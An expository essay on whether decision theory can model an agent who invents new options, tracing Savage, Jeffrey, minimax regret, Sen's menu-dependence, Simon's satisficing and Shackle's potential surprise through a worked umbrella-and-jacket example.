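# Can Decision Theory Model an Agent That Creates New Options?

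## What a decision problem contains

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what she should choose. Its standard form, expected utility theory, took its modern shape in the mid-twentieth century, and economists, statisticians and philosophers all use it. The theory starts from a list of options and ranks them by how likely the agent thinks their outcomes are and how much she wants those outcomes. It includes detailed rules for changing the ranking when she learns something, but in its basic form it has no rule for adding options to the list. People add options all the time, by remembering a forgotten alternative, buying a tool or inventing something. Theorists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether the theory can model an agent who does this.

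A woman about to go for a walk can carry an umbrella or go without one. These are her options, or acts. It will rain or stay dry, and these are the states, the ways the world might be that matter to the decision and lie outside her control. Each act in each state has a consequence for her, such as getting soaked if she goes without the umbrella and it rains. She assigns rain a probability of 0.4 and gives each of the four consequences a utility, a number that represents how much she values it.

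| | Rain (0.4) | Dry (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4, and going without it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.0. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she leaves the umbrella at home.

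The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, but the walker's preferences determine the other utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method for finding these utilities with lotteries, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. For example, we can assign 0 to the soaking and 10 to the dry walk with free hands. If the walker is indifferent between a rainy walk under the umbrella and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the dry walk and a 0.4 chance of the soaking, then the rainy walk under the umbrella has a utility of 6.

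### Changing the numbers, and adding a row

Suppose she looks out of the window and sees dark clouds. Before looking, she gave clouds with rain a probability of 0.28, clouds without rain 0.12, a clear sky with rain 0.12, and a clear sky without rain 0.48. The standard rule for learning, conditioning, is that the possibilities she has ruled out drop to zero and the rest keep their relative probabilities. Both clear-sky cases go. The two cloudy ones stay in the proportion 28 to 12, so the probability of rain is now 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7. The umbrella is worth 5.7 and going without is worth 3.0, and she takes the umbrella. (The tipping point is a probability of 5/11, a little over 0.45.)

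Her tastes might change instead. Suppose she now cares less about having her hands free, so the utility of a dry walk without the umbrella falls from 10 to 6. If the probability of rain is again 0.4, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 3.6, and taking it is once more the better choice.

We can now add a third act, wearing a hooded jacket, with utility 5 in rain and 8 in dry weather. At the original probabilities and utilities, its expected utility is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8, higher than that of either other act. On the cloudy morning, its expected utility would also have been higher than the umbrella's, 5.9 compared with 5.7. With the original utilities, the jacket is the best of the three acts for any probability of rain between about 0.29 and 0.75.

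Neither revision could have led her to the new option. Conditioning changes the column probabilities, and a change of taste changes the utilities in the cells. Whatever the probabilities and utilities, the best act in a two-row table is one of the two already listed.

The standard theory does supply one kind of new row. She could resolve to look at the sky first, then take the umbrella if it is cloudy and leave it if it is clear. Under a clear sky the probability of rain is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2 and going without is worth 8.0, so the whole plan is worth 0.4 × 5.7 + 0.6 × 8.0 = 7.08. The gain is an example of a general result. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility and learns by conditioning will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision. But she can assemble this plan from the two existing rows, taking the cloudy half from the umbrella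 row and the clear half from the other, whereas the jacket brings in consequences that neither row contains.

### Three ways to get a jacket

Yesterday she passed a shop where she could have bought it, and she could see that buying it would give her a larger menu this morning. A menu is a set of options from which an agent will choose later. Her choice at the shop is part of an ordinary decision tree, a diagram in which branches stand for choices and lead to further choices, and she solves it from the end backwards. Her best option in the morning has a utility of 6.8 if she buys and 6.0 if she does not, so she should buy if paying the price would lower her utility by less than 0.8.

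Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), which gave the theory its best-known form, treats such cases this way. His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. If she breaks it into the bowl and it is rotten, she will have to find something else for breakfast, so one decision seems to lead to another. Savage replied that the acts should be listed in more detail. "Break into bowl" should be replaced by "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", and by a similar act for each other fallback. A chain of decisions then becomes a single choice among plans, and a set of acts is worth as much as the best act in it. The theory can handle the walker's purchase in the same way because her description of the problem included the jacket from the start, so buying it changes what she can do but not what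 she can describe.

Alternatively, the jacket may have hung behind the door for years, unnoticed until this morning. Or she may live where nobody has ever thought of sewing a hood onto a jacket, and one wet day she thinks of it. In both cases yesterday's table had no row for the jacket and no branch leading to one. This is unawareness, which means she had no attitude to the possibility at all, rather than giving it probability zero.

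In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson treat failing to notice a possibility and being unable to conceive of it as the same kind of unawareness. They count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision there and then, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Someone who forgets to think about her health when choosing a career fails that test, as did the people who planned Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904, who could hardly have considered large-scale wind or solar power. The test seems right for the moment of choice, since the row is missing either way. Steele and Stefánsson add that the line between absent-mindedness and a lack of concepts is far from sharp. In one of their cases, which falls somewhere between the two, a conservationist who wants to get rid of an invasive cactus weighs releasing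 a moth that may eat it against digging it up by hand, and never considers a targeted chemical.

The two cases differ in what the agent could have done about the gap. The agent could have found the forgotten jacket by looking behind the door, or a friend could have pointed to it, but no friend could have pointed to a garment that nobody had yet described.

### Savage's functions and Jeffrey's propositions

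What it means to add a row depends on what a row is, and the two main versions of the theory differ on this. Savage kept acts, states and consequences strictly apart. A state is a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect out. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so that two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act. Writing *f*(*s*) for the consequence of act *f* in state *s*, *P* for probability and *u* for utility, the expected utility of *f* is

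*U*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)),

with the sum running over all the states. If the agent is unsure what an act would lead to, Savage turned that doubt into more states. A cook who does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelette has four states to consider, two for the egg and two for the culinary question. Probabilities attach to states and basic utilities to consequences, and acts get their value from the two together. (Savage's theorem also needs the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, including many that nobody could perform.)

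Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), dropped the separation. For him acts, states and consequences are all propositions, things that can be true or false, and the agent has both a probability and a desirability for each of them. An act is simply a proposition that she can make true. The desirability of a proposition *p* is the average over the different ways *p*₁, *p*₂, … in which it could be true:

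*Des*(*p*) = Σ *P*(*p*ᵢ | *p*) · *Des*(*p*ᵢ),

where *P*(*p*ᵢ | *p*) is the probability of *p*ᵢ given *p*. If carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather, this gives the walker the same 5.4 and 6.0 as before. The formulas differ where acts bear on states. A smoker deciding whether to quit would naturally divide the future by how long she will live, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Savage's theory does not allow that, because smoking changes those probabilities. She would have to take as her states the ways her body might react to smoking. Jeffrey's formula already uses probabilities conditional on the act, so she can describe her problem as she sees it.

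The two frameworks represent the jacket differently. In Savage's, it is a new function, and the set of consequences must also grow because it did not include a walk in a hood. In Jeffrey's, the proposition "she takes no umbrella" is true whether she goes out bare-headed or in the jacket. Once she has both in mind, the proposition's desirability is the average of 6.0 and 6.8, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to do each. If she gives the jacket one chance in four, the desirability is 6.2. So the same discovery can count as adding a new act or as splitting an old one, depending on how she had described her acts.

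### Small worlds

The umbrella table leaves out nearly everything. A dry walk may end in a chance meeting or a twisted ankle, and the 10 in its cell is an average over such outcomes. Savage acknowledged this, and called a simplified problem that ignores most of the distinctions the agent could draw a "small world". Each state of a small world corresponds to a set of states of a larger one, and a small-world consequence, such as owning a convertible, is an act with uncertain consequences in the larger world. The grand world is the limiting case, in which every distinction is drawn and a person makes one decision in her life, how to live.

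Nobody can survey every policy for a whole life in every detail and then choose one. Savage called the demand to do so "utterly ridiculous", because people cannot manage as much even for a picnic or a game of chess. He used the proverb "Look before you leap" for settling everything in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for waiting. His compromise was to settle everything in advance only within a "small world", a problem limited enough to make this possible. He could not say in general how to choose the small world, and he suspected that it was a matter of judgment and experience.

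Savage found one way the choice of small world can go wrong. Suppose an observer wants to infer the walker's probability of rain from her bets, and the prize is a ticket to an open-air pool that day. Compared with no ticket, it is worth 10 to her if the day is dry and 2 if it is wet, but the observer's small world has only the consequences "ticket" and "no ticket". Her probability of rain is 0.4, so a bet that pays the ticket in rain is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to her, and one that pays it in dry weather is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her preferences are consistent, but the observer will infer a probability of rain of 0.8 / 6.8, or about 0.12. Savage proved that in any small world that satisfies all his axioms, the utilities are correct, but the probabilities may be wrong unless the advantage of one prize over another is independent of the events people bet on. He thought such errors unlikely, but he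 had no practical test for them that did not rely on the grand world.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Ken Binmore (2017) reads Savage as confining his theory to small worlds, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. This reading of Savage goes a little further than what Savage wrote. Savage ridiculed the "look before you leap" principle when carried to its extreme, but he still used the grand decision as the idealisation behind the whole book. *Making decisions in large worlds* gives a more useful definition for this report, on which a world is large if it contains bridges that the agent cannot cross before she comes to them. An option she has not yet conceived is such a bridge.

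This omission also differs from the kind Savage studied. The observer with the pool ticket could repair his small world by distinguishing wet days at the pool from dry ones, a distinction he already understands. The walker never had a larger table to simplify, because she has never thought of the hooded jacket that would be its third row.

### Two readings of "can be modelled"

Savage's theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, she can be represented as maximising expected utility relative to some probabilities and utilities, whether or not she calculates anything. Suppose the walker goes without an umbrella on Monday, thinks of the jacket that night, and wears it on Tuesday, with the chance of rain at 0.4 on both days. An observer looking back on Wednesday can represent her as taking the better of two acts on Monday and the best of three on Tuesday, using one set of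 probabilities and utilities for both days. In this sense the theory can model an agent whose options grow.

On the other reading, she can use the theory beforehand to work out what to do. On Monday morning it gives "go without", and it could not have given "wear the jacket", however careful she was with her table. Savage said he wanted his postulates mainly for this kind of use, to police his own decisions for consistency and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones, though he allowed that they could also crudely predict how people behave.

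Success on the first reading comes easily, perhaps too easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that one can make almost any preferences look consistent by redescribing the options. The observer's verdict also depends on whose list of options he uses. If the jacket was hanging behind the door on Monday, an observer who counts three options finds that the walker settled for 6.0 when she could have had 6.8. An observer who counts only the options she considered finds nothing wrong, and the axioms are compatible with either list.

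José Luis Bermúdez holds that assessing an agent's rationality includes asking whether she has identified all the acts available to her. In a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Lara Buchak (2009) pointed out that, on his own account, an agent cannot use the theory to deliberate about how she has set up her problem. She suggested that one possible response is to say that a person who misses an available option can be criticized for something other than decision-theoretic irrationality. On that view, the walker who overlooks the jacket behind her own door has made a mistake but has not broken any rule of decision theory.

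## Adding an option to a finished decision problem, 1951 to 1993

Suppose the walker has often borrowed a friend's hooded jacket. She knows what a wet walk in a hood is like and what a dry one is like, and gives them utilities of 5 and 8. She owns no such jacket herself, so this morning she lists only the umbrella and going without. Then a parcel arrives with a jacket in it. An option cannot turn up more easily than this, because the jacket brings no state and no consequence that she had not already considered. (Some new acts also force an agent to redraw her states, which is a harder problem.)

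### An option that already had its place

In Savage's theory, the walker's preferences do not have to change when the parcel arrives, because she has already ranked every function from states to consequences, whether or not she can perform it. She has two states and six consequences in mind, including the two in which she wears a hood, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions to rank. Until this morning she could perform two of them, and the parcel makes a third available, the jacket. She had already ranked the jacket, at 6.8, above going without an umbrella, at 6.0. She ranked both below the function that gives her the umbrella if it rains and free hands if it stays dry, at 8.4, which she could have only with a perfect forecast.

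It follows that the best expected utility she can attain cannot fall. Write *v*(*F*) for the expected utility of the best act in a set *F*. If a larger set *G* contains everything in *F*, then *v*(*G*) ≥ *v*(*F*), because she can still take whichever act was best in *F*. (An infinite set may have no best act. Savage's example is a person who may choose any income below $100,000 a year. The value of the set is then the least upper bound of the expected utilities.)

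Adding an option also leaves the order of the old ones unchanged, because the expected utility of an act depends only on its own consequences, their utilities and the probabilities of the states. Adding the jacket can therefore lead the walker to choose the jacket, but not the umbrella she had rejected. If the jacket had been worth only 5.8, she would still have gone out without an umbrella.

Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, though they use the same name for several other conditions. When the list of options grows, the agent may switch to a new option but never from one old option to another. So if the walker overlooks an option, she still compares the listed options correctly, and she loses something only when the overlooked option was better than the best one she listed.

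### Ranking acts that are not on offer

This solution requires her to have preferences among 36 acts, most of which she has never considered and could not perform. It is not obvious what it means to have such a preference. Savage wanted preferences to be observable in choices, at least in principle, and he saw the difficulty. He imagined a hot man who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Offered all three, the man takes the swim. The experimenter can no longer find out how he ranks the other two, because asking him to choose between them now would be asking him to choose between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer.

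The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested a way around this. The man ranks all three, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher, so he has a reason to report the whole ranking honestly. But the experimenter must be able to supply all three. For a theory meant to guide one's own decisions, Savage was content to ask what you would do if only these two acts were available.

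A person may be unable to compare two options. Savage considered allowing some acts to be incomparable, but guessed that the theory would lose much of its power and gain little realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, many philosophers now hold that rationality does not require an agent to compare every pair of options. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that her preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that she could complete them without breaking the other rules. This weaker requirement seems to be enough for the parcel. The walker need not have ranked the jacket last night, as long as she can fill in its two cells when it arrives and take the average.

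Constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state, have caused the most dispute. Savage uses them to define preferences among consequences. On his definition, the walker prefers a dry walk with free hands to a soaking if she prefers an act that yields the dry walk in all weather to one that yields the soaking in all weather. The first act would have to keep her dry with her hands free even in rain, and the second would have to soak her with rain even when none fell.

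Coarser descriptions help a little. Savage suggested thinking of consequences as states of the person, and a person can have wet clothes on a dry day. But coarse consequences can violate his third postulate, which says that learning which state holds never reverses a preference between consequences. In his example, someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic would not be near water. Savage replied that owning the suit is not really a consequence, and that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket and no use for it. This protects the third postulate but makes the constant acts stranger, because one of them must provide a refreshing swim at a picnic with no water.

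In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described another case, in which a man's wife faces a dangerous operation and money will mean little to him if she dies. Savage admitted the difficulty, but said he could imagine the wife dying medically and still being restored to her husband in good health. His theory requires that any consequence can go with any state. John Broome later called this the "rectangular field assumption", and many philosophers regard it as a serious defect. Jeffrey's theory does not make the assumption, because it assigns no desirability to impossible propositions.

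It matters less for the parcel, because Savage uses the constant acts to prove that preferences yield utilities. A walker who already has her utilities can evaluate the jacket without imagining rain on a dry day.

### Minimax regret

The old options may not keep their order under a different rule for choosing. Suppose the walker refuses to put any probability on rain. Many statisticians of the 1940s thought that probability applied only to repeatable events, so they could not use expected utility for most decisions. Abraham Wald had proposed a minimax rule for them, which ranks acts only by how badly each could turn out. Savage's paper *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) gave the rule the form now known as minimax regret.

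The regret of an act in a state is the difference between the most that any available act would have paid in that state and what this act pays:

*R*(*f*, *s*) = max *u*(*g*(*s*)) − *u*(*f*(*s*)), for *g* among the available acts.

The agent finds the greatest regret each act could bring and chooses the act for which it is smallest. (Savage preferred the word "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional.) The rule is appealing because the agent can tell anyone who recommends a different act the most she could lose by her choice, whatever the state, and her critic often cannot give as low a limit for the other act.

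Let A be taking the umbrella and B going without it, with the same utilities as before. Let C be going without the umbrella and wearing new suede shoes, which would be a delight in dry weather and a disaster in rain.

| | Rain | Dry | Greatest regret, A and B only | Greatest regret, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: umbrella | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| B: no umbrella | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C: suede shoes | −3 | 14 | | 9 |

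With only A and B available, A falls 5 short of the best act if the day is dry, and B falls 6 short if it rains, so she takes the umbrella. Adding the shoes raises the best dry-day result from 10 to 14, which adds 4 to the dry-day regret of both old acts. A's greatest regret was already on dry days, so it rises to 9. B's greatest regret is still 6, because it occurs in rain, where nothing has changed. She now leaves both the umbrella and the shoes at home.

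An expected-utility maximiser could not do this. With all three acts available, C is best if the probability of rain is below one half and A is best if it is above, so no probability would lead her to choose B. Savage's full rule lets the agent randomise, and here she would toss a fair coin to choose between A and C. But Savage showed that even with randomising, adding an act can replace all the acts the rule had recommended with other old acts, while the new act itself goes unused.

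The statistician Herman Chernoff made this an objection to the rule in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954). He argued that if A is the best of the old acts when only those are available, it is absurd to call B the best of them once a new act is added. His ideas had been circulating for some years. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) notes that Leonid Hurwicz, who characterised such rules in 1951, took his axioms from a Chernoff discussion paper.

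Savage accepted the point and illustrated it with a joke about a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore asks for a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. But he denied that it was fatal, because nobody he knew of claimed that the rule picks the best act. He said people used it as a rule of thumb when they could not say what "best" meant. He also thought the pattern quite natural in a group, where the rule depends on how far each member judges an act to fall short of the best one. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck.

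This defense works well enough for a single decision with a fixed list of options, but much less well for an agent whose list grows. Under minimax regret, the walker cannot know whether to take the umbrella until she knows about every pair of shoes she might have worn, including those she would never choose. Other people can therefore change her decision about the umbrella by offering her something she will turn down.

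Other rules for choosing without probabilities avoid this fault but have different ones. One rule is to choose the act whose worst outcome is best. It selects the umbrella both before and after the shoes arrive, since the umbrella's worst outcome is 5 and those of the other two acts are 0 and −3. But Savage pointed out that this rule violates his sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. Suppose two acts both pay 0 in rain, while in dry weather one pays 10 and the other 5. The rule ranks them equally. If both paid 20 in rain instead, the rule would favour the first, even though the two acts would still pay the same in rain.

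Chernoff listed the properties a good criterion should have and found that no criterion had them all. When he gave up one requirement, the only criterion left was to treat all states as equally likely, and its answer depends on whether the agent counts drizzle and downpour as one state or two. Twenty years later, in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) listed eight desirable properties that none of the common criteria satisfied together. An iterated version of minimax regret satisfied all eight, but only in decision problems that met certain conditions, and Nordbrock gave examples to show that the conditions were needed.

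### When the menu carries news

Sensible people can also switch between old options without using minimax regret. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders a plainer dish instead of steak. When he learns that the kitchen also serves frog's legs, which he does not want, he changes his order to steak.

He has learned something about the cook. Suppose he values steak at 10 from a good kitchen and 0 from a bad one, values the plainer dish at 6 from either, and thinks the two kinds of kitchen are equally likely. Steak has an expected utility of 5, so he orders the plainer dish. If six in ten good kitchens serve frog's legs and only one in ten bad kitchens does, learning that this kitchen serves them raises the probability that it is good to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86, and the expected utility of steak to about 8.6.

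Expected utility theory can account for this. The waiter's remark added a row to the table and also changed the column probabilities, and the customer switched because the probabilities changed. If the waiter had said that frog's legs were usually on the menu but had run out tonight, the customer would still have switched to steak, even without a new option. Marek Hudík's *When x Becomes x′* gives an opposite case, in which a patient drops her preferred physician on learning that he also offers homeopathic treatment.

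In other cases, separating the news from the option does not help. Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest politely takes nothing if one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple if two are left. If *x* is taking nothing and *y* and *z* are taking one apple or the other, she chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*} and *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}. This is the same pattern as the butcher's customer, but there is nothing wrong with her choices. She has not learned anything about apples. The second apple has to be available, because its presence makes it polite to take the first.

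Fasting, another of Sen's examples, works the same way. A protester who can eat only very little or nothing may eat the little there is. If someone also offers him a full meal, he may refuse all food, because eating nothing would now be a fast.

### Redescribing the consequences

The standard reply is that the options in these examples were never the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a general form of this reply to Broome. An agent's ranking should vary with the context of choice only if the context affects how she sees an option, and the option's description should then include that effect. On this view, the guest first chose between nothing and the last apple, then between nothing and an apple that left another in the bowl, so she did not reverse her ranking of any two options.

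Hudík turns this into a formal test. He represents each option as a row of characteristics as the agent perceives them, and her attention as a diagonal matrix *R* with a 1 for each characteristic she takes into account and a 0 for each one she ignores. Two options *x*′ and *x*″ are the same for her if *x*′*R* = *x*″*R*. Suppose the characteristics are taste and politeness, the last apple is (8, 0), and one of two apples is (8, 1). A guest who attends to both characteristics sees two different options. A guest with no interest in manners has a 0 in the second place on the diagonal, so both apples become (8, 0). If she still chose as the polite guest does, she would be inconsistent.

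Redescription is a useful way to restore consistency when the agent cares about the added feature for reasons we can state, and when the feature also applies to menus we have not yet seen. The politeness explanation meets both conditions. It predicts that the guest will take the apple if the host says there is a full bowl in the kitchen, and that she will leave the last pear. If she takes the last pear, that is evidence against the explanation.

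Independence of irrelevant alternatives becomes empty if we write the whole menu into every consequence. "An umbrella on a dry day, chosen from A and B" and "an umbrella on a dry day, chosen from A, B and C" then count as different things. No option can now appear on two different menus, so no pair of choices can violate the condition. The butcher's customer and the walker who left her umbrella behind because of shoes she did not wear are as consistent as the guest.

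Savage recognized this danger in a similar case, in which a sick man refuses to be told whether his illness is fatal, although the information is free. One can save the theory by saying that knowing would take away his peace of mind. Savage thought this might be right, though he allowed that it could seem forced. He did not believe there was a firm rule for when such reinterpretations go too far. He noted that the conservation of energy owes its success mainly to facts about nature, but partly to physicists' willingness to define new kinds of energy so that the law stays true.

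Broome does propose a limit, which is that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This would let us distinguish outcomes by good manners, but probably not by the bare fact that the butcher has geese. But to apply the limit we must already know what it is rational to care about, and we cannot learn that from choices alone. Accepting Broome's limit therefore seems to mean conceding what Sen was arguing for on this point.

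Redescription also brings back the problem of acts that are not on offer. Savage explains a preference between two acts as what the agent would choose if no other act were available. The guest has to rank "take nothing" against "take an apple and leave another in the bowl", but she can never face a choice between only those two, because the apple left in the bowl is a third thing she could take.

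It also gives an agent with a new option more work than filling in one row. Once there is a second apple, the first is one of two rather than the last, and the guest can't infer the utility of taking one of two apples from the utility of taking the last one. When the parcel came, the walker could leave the umbrella at 5.4 because a walk under an umbrella was worth the same to her whether or not there was a jacket in the hall. If she would feel foolish carrying an umbrella when she could have worn the jacket, both cells in the umbrella row change as well, and she has to compare taking the umbrella with going without it again.

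## The objection that options must first be invented, 1955 to 2011

The walker's jacket came in a parcel, a waiter told the customer about the frog's legs, and a host put the second apple in the bowl. Each time somebody else supplied the new option, and the agent only had to rank it. Several critics have argued that decision theory begins too late, since somebody must come up with the options before anyone can rank them. Some of these critics meant only that people cannot survey all their options, while others meant that no complete list of options exists.

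### Simon's rule for stopping

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wanted to replace "economic man" with an agent who has no more information and computing power than real people. He distinguished the set *A* of everything the agent could do from the smaller set of alternatives she considers. He said there was no evidence that people do or can calculate expected utilities in choices of any complexity.

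He proposed that the agent sort outcomes into just two kinds, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The line between them is her aspiration level. Someone selling a house, for example, might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The agent then proceeds like this:

1. She takes up one alternative and works out what it could lead to.
2. If every outcome she thinks possible is satisfactory, she chooses that alternative and stops looking.
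3. If some possible outcome is unsatisfactory, she goes on to the next alternative.
4. If alternatives keep failing, she lowers her aspiration level or looks for alternatives she had not been considering. If satisfactory ones turn up easily, her aspiration level rises.

This procedure is now called satisficing. If the house seller gets an offer of $14,000 and then one of $16,000, she takes the $16,000, even if the next buyer would have paid $25,000. Simon expected the objection that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before she sees the next. A seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the best price to hold out for, and later theories of search made this calculation central. Simon thought an ordinary seller would start by holding out for a high price and adjust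 it as offers came in.

Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he found that examining fewer than 100 was enough. The player needs only a move that leads to a position he can recognise as won, even if it isn't the best move.

Simon gives up maximising. Suppose the walker counts any outcome worth at least 5 as satisfactory. Going without an umbrella fails, because it is worth 0 if it rains. The umbrella is worth at least 5 in either weather, so she takes it and stops looking, although going without has the higher expected utility. The jacket would also have passed, so if both had been in the hall, she would have taken whichever she thought of first. Simon admitted that no theory predicted the order in which a chess player examines his moves, so his rule often leaves the choice unpredictable.

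Simon also gave up the single scale of value. An agent may have several aims with no rate of exchange between them, so she needs an aspiration level for each. The walker may want to stay dry and keep her hands free, but the umbrella takes up a hand and she would get wet without it. She can stop insisting on free hands and take the umbrella, or she can keep both demands and search until she finds the jacket behind the door. Simon called an organism more persistent the more it relies on widening the search rather than lowering its standards. If the agent knew how much effort it took to discover alternatives, she could work out how persistent to be, but he thought that in general she does not know this.

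Experiments give some support to the stopping rule. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin found that most subjects searched options in sequence and stopped when they reached a satisfactory level. Both that level and the order of search changed with the experimental conditions.

But these subjects were searching among options that already existed, and so is Simon's agent. When she widens her search, she adds alternatives that were already in *A*. This fits the forgotten jacket well, but it fits a jacket nobody has yet thought of only if we are willing to say that *A* contains undescribed garments. In *The Origins of Options*, Smaldino and Richerson (2012) made the general complaint that models of sequential search deal with when to stop searching and cannot explain how new options arise.

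Simon did notice people inventing options. In a footnote, he described giving students and friends a problem about a hot-dog stand, devised by the economist Franco Modigliani, in which one alternative could bring either a very large profit or ruin and nobody could compute the odds. His subjects were extremely reluctant to keep to the alternatives the problem allowed, and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event. This evidence is casual, as Simon said himself, but it suggests that a bad set of options is one thing that prompts people to invent new ones.

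### Shackle and the incomplete list

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle went further than Simon. In *Decision* (1986), he described the decision maker as originating everything he chooses among, both the actions and the rival sequels he imagines for each. This decision maker keeps inventing until a deadline, whereas Simon's agent stops once she is satisfied. Shackle had written in an earlier paper, also called *Decision* (1974), that decision is "not, in its ultimate nature, calculation, but origination". He developed the idea in *Decision, Order and Time* (1961) and *Epistemics and Economics* (1972), and returned to it in *Imagination and the Nature of Choice* (1979).

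Shackle drew a conclusion about probability from this, which he explains most plainly in his encyclopedia article *Economic Expectations*. Probabilities distributed over a list of outcomes must add up to 1, which represents certainty that whatever happens will be on the list. An agent who expects to think of further outcomes tomorrow has no justification for that certainty today.

The argument does not apply directly to a missing act, because probabilities belong to the columns of a decision table, and the walker's 0.4 and 0.6 add up to 1 whether or not she has thought of the jacket. The problem arises when someone's inventions affect what an act will lead to. A manufacturer considering a bigger umbrella factory should worry about rain, fashion and the price of steel, but also about the hooded jacket, which may ruin her and which she has never imagined. Shackle thought this predicament was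 general, because the outcome of one person's action depends on what other people choose, now and later, and if they really originate their choices, nobody can know the outcome in advance.

His alternative to probability was potential surprise, the degree of surprise the agent would feel if a given outcome occurred. It is zero for an outcome she considers perfectly possible and highest for one she considers impossible. She judges each outcome separately, and the values need not add up to a fixed total. Suppose the manufacturer is considering four outcomes, with surprise measured from 0 to 1 and gains and losses in thousands of pounds.

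| If she builds | Gain or loss | Probability | Potential surprise | Pull on attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports take off | +100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Sales grow as before | +40 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 |
| Two dry summers | −30 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 |
| A rival halves its prices | −80 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 20 |

The expected gain is 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 − 0.3 × 30 − 0.1 × 80 = 19. Shackle distrusted such averages because only one of the outcomes can happen. He supposed instead that an outcome holds the agent's attention more strongly the larger its gain or loss and the less surprising it would be. He did not tie the theory to one formula. The last column uses a simple one, which multiplies the size of the gain or loss by one minus the potential surprise. The agent then judges the scheme by the gain and the loss that hold their attention most strongly, which Shackle called the scheme's focus values. Here they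 are +100 and −30.

Now somebody suggests that people might start wearing hoods. She estimates this would lose her 60 and gives it a potential surprise of 0.25, so its pull on her attention is 60 × 0.75 = 45. The focus loss changes from 30 to 60, and she may well decide against the factory. The other four rows stay the same. If she had used probabilities and wanted to give the hoods 0.2, she would have had to take that 0.2 from the other outcomes, although she had learned nothing new about exports or dry summers.

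A defender of probability can answer that she should have reserved some for a fifth row, "anything else". Shackle called such a row the residual hypothesis. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, reports that Shackle used one himself but thought it an "insidious fallacy" to suppose that it could rescue probability. The agent can't tell how much to reserve. If she reserves too little, as psychologists have found people tend to do, she will eventually have to lower the probabilities of the old outcomes to make room for new ones. Potential surprise avoids this difficulty because she can regard "anything else" as perfectly possible without making the other rows any less possible.

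This is a real advantage, but it doesn't take her very far. "Anything else" has no gain or loss attached, so she cannot work out its pull on her attention, and it cannot supply a focus value. Before anyone mentions hoods, she can sincerely say that something unforeseen might happen, and her focus values are still +100 and −30. The same goes for acts. "Some scheme I have not thought of" has no imagined sequels, and she cannot compare it with building the factory. Shackle's method lets the list grow without disturbing the old entries, but it gives her no advice about the entries still missing. (Some later formal models do give the catch-all a utility.)

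Shackle's 1949 book, in which he rejected probabilities as decision weights, briefly made him a star among theorists of uncertainty, according to *Potential Surprise and Choice* (Earl and Littleboy 2014). But by the mid-1950s Savage's theory had become the standard one. *Shackle versus Savage* (Zappia and Basili 2005) partly blames Shackle for not fully understanding his critics or developing their suggestions. Another reason, according to *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* (Zappia 2022), was Savage's close ties to the Cowles Commission, a research group that wanted economics built on rigorous mathematical models. Simon had worked on his 1955 paper with the same group.

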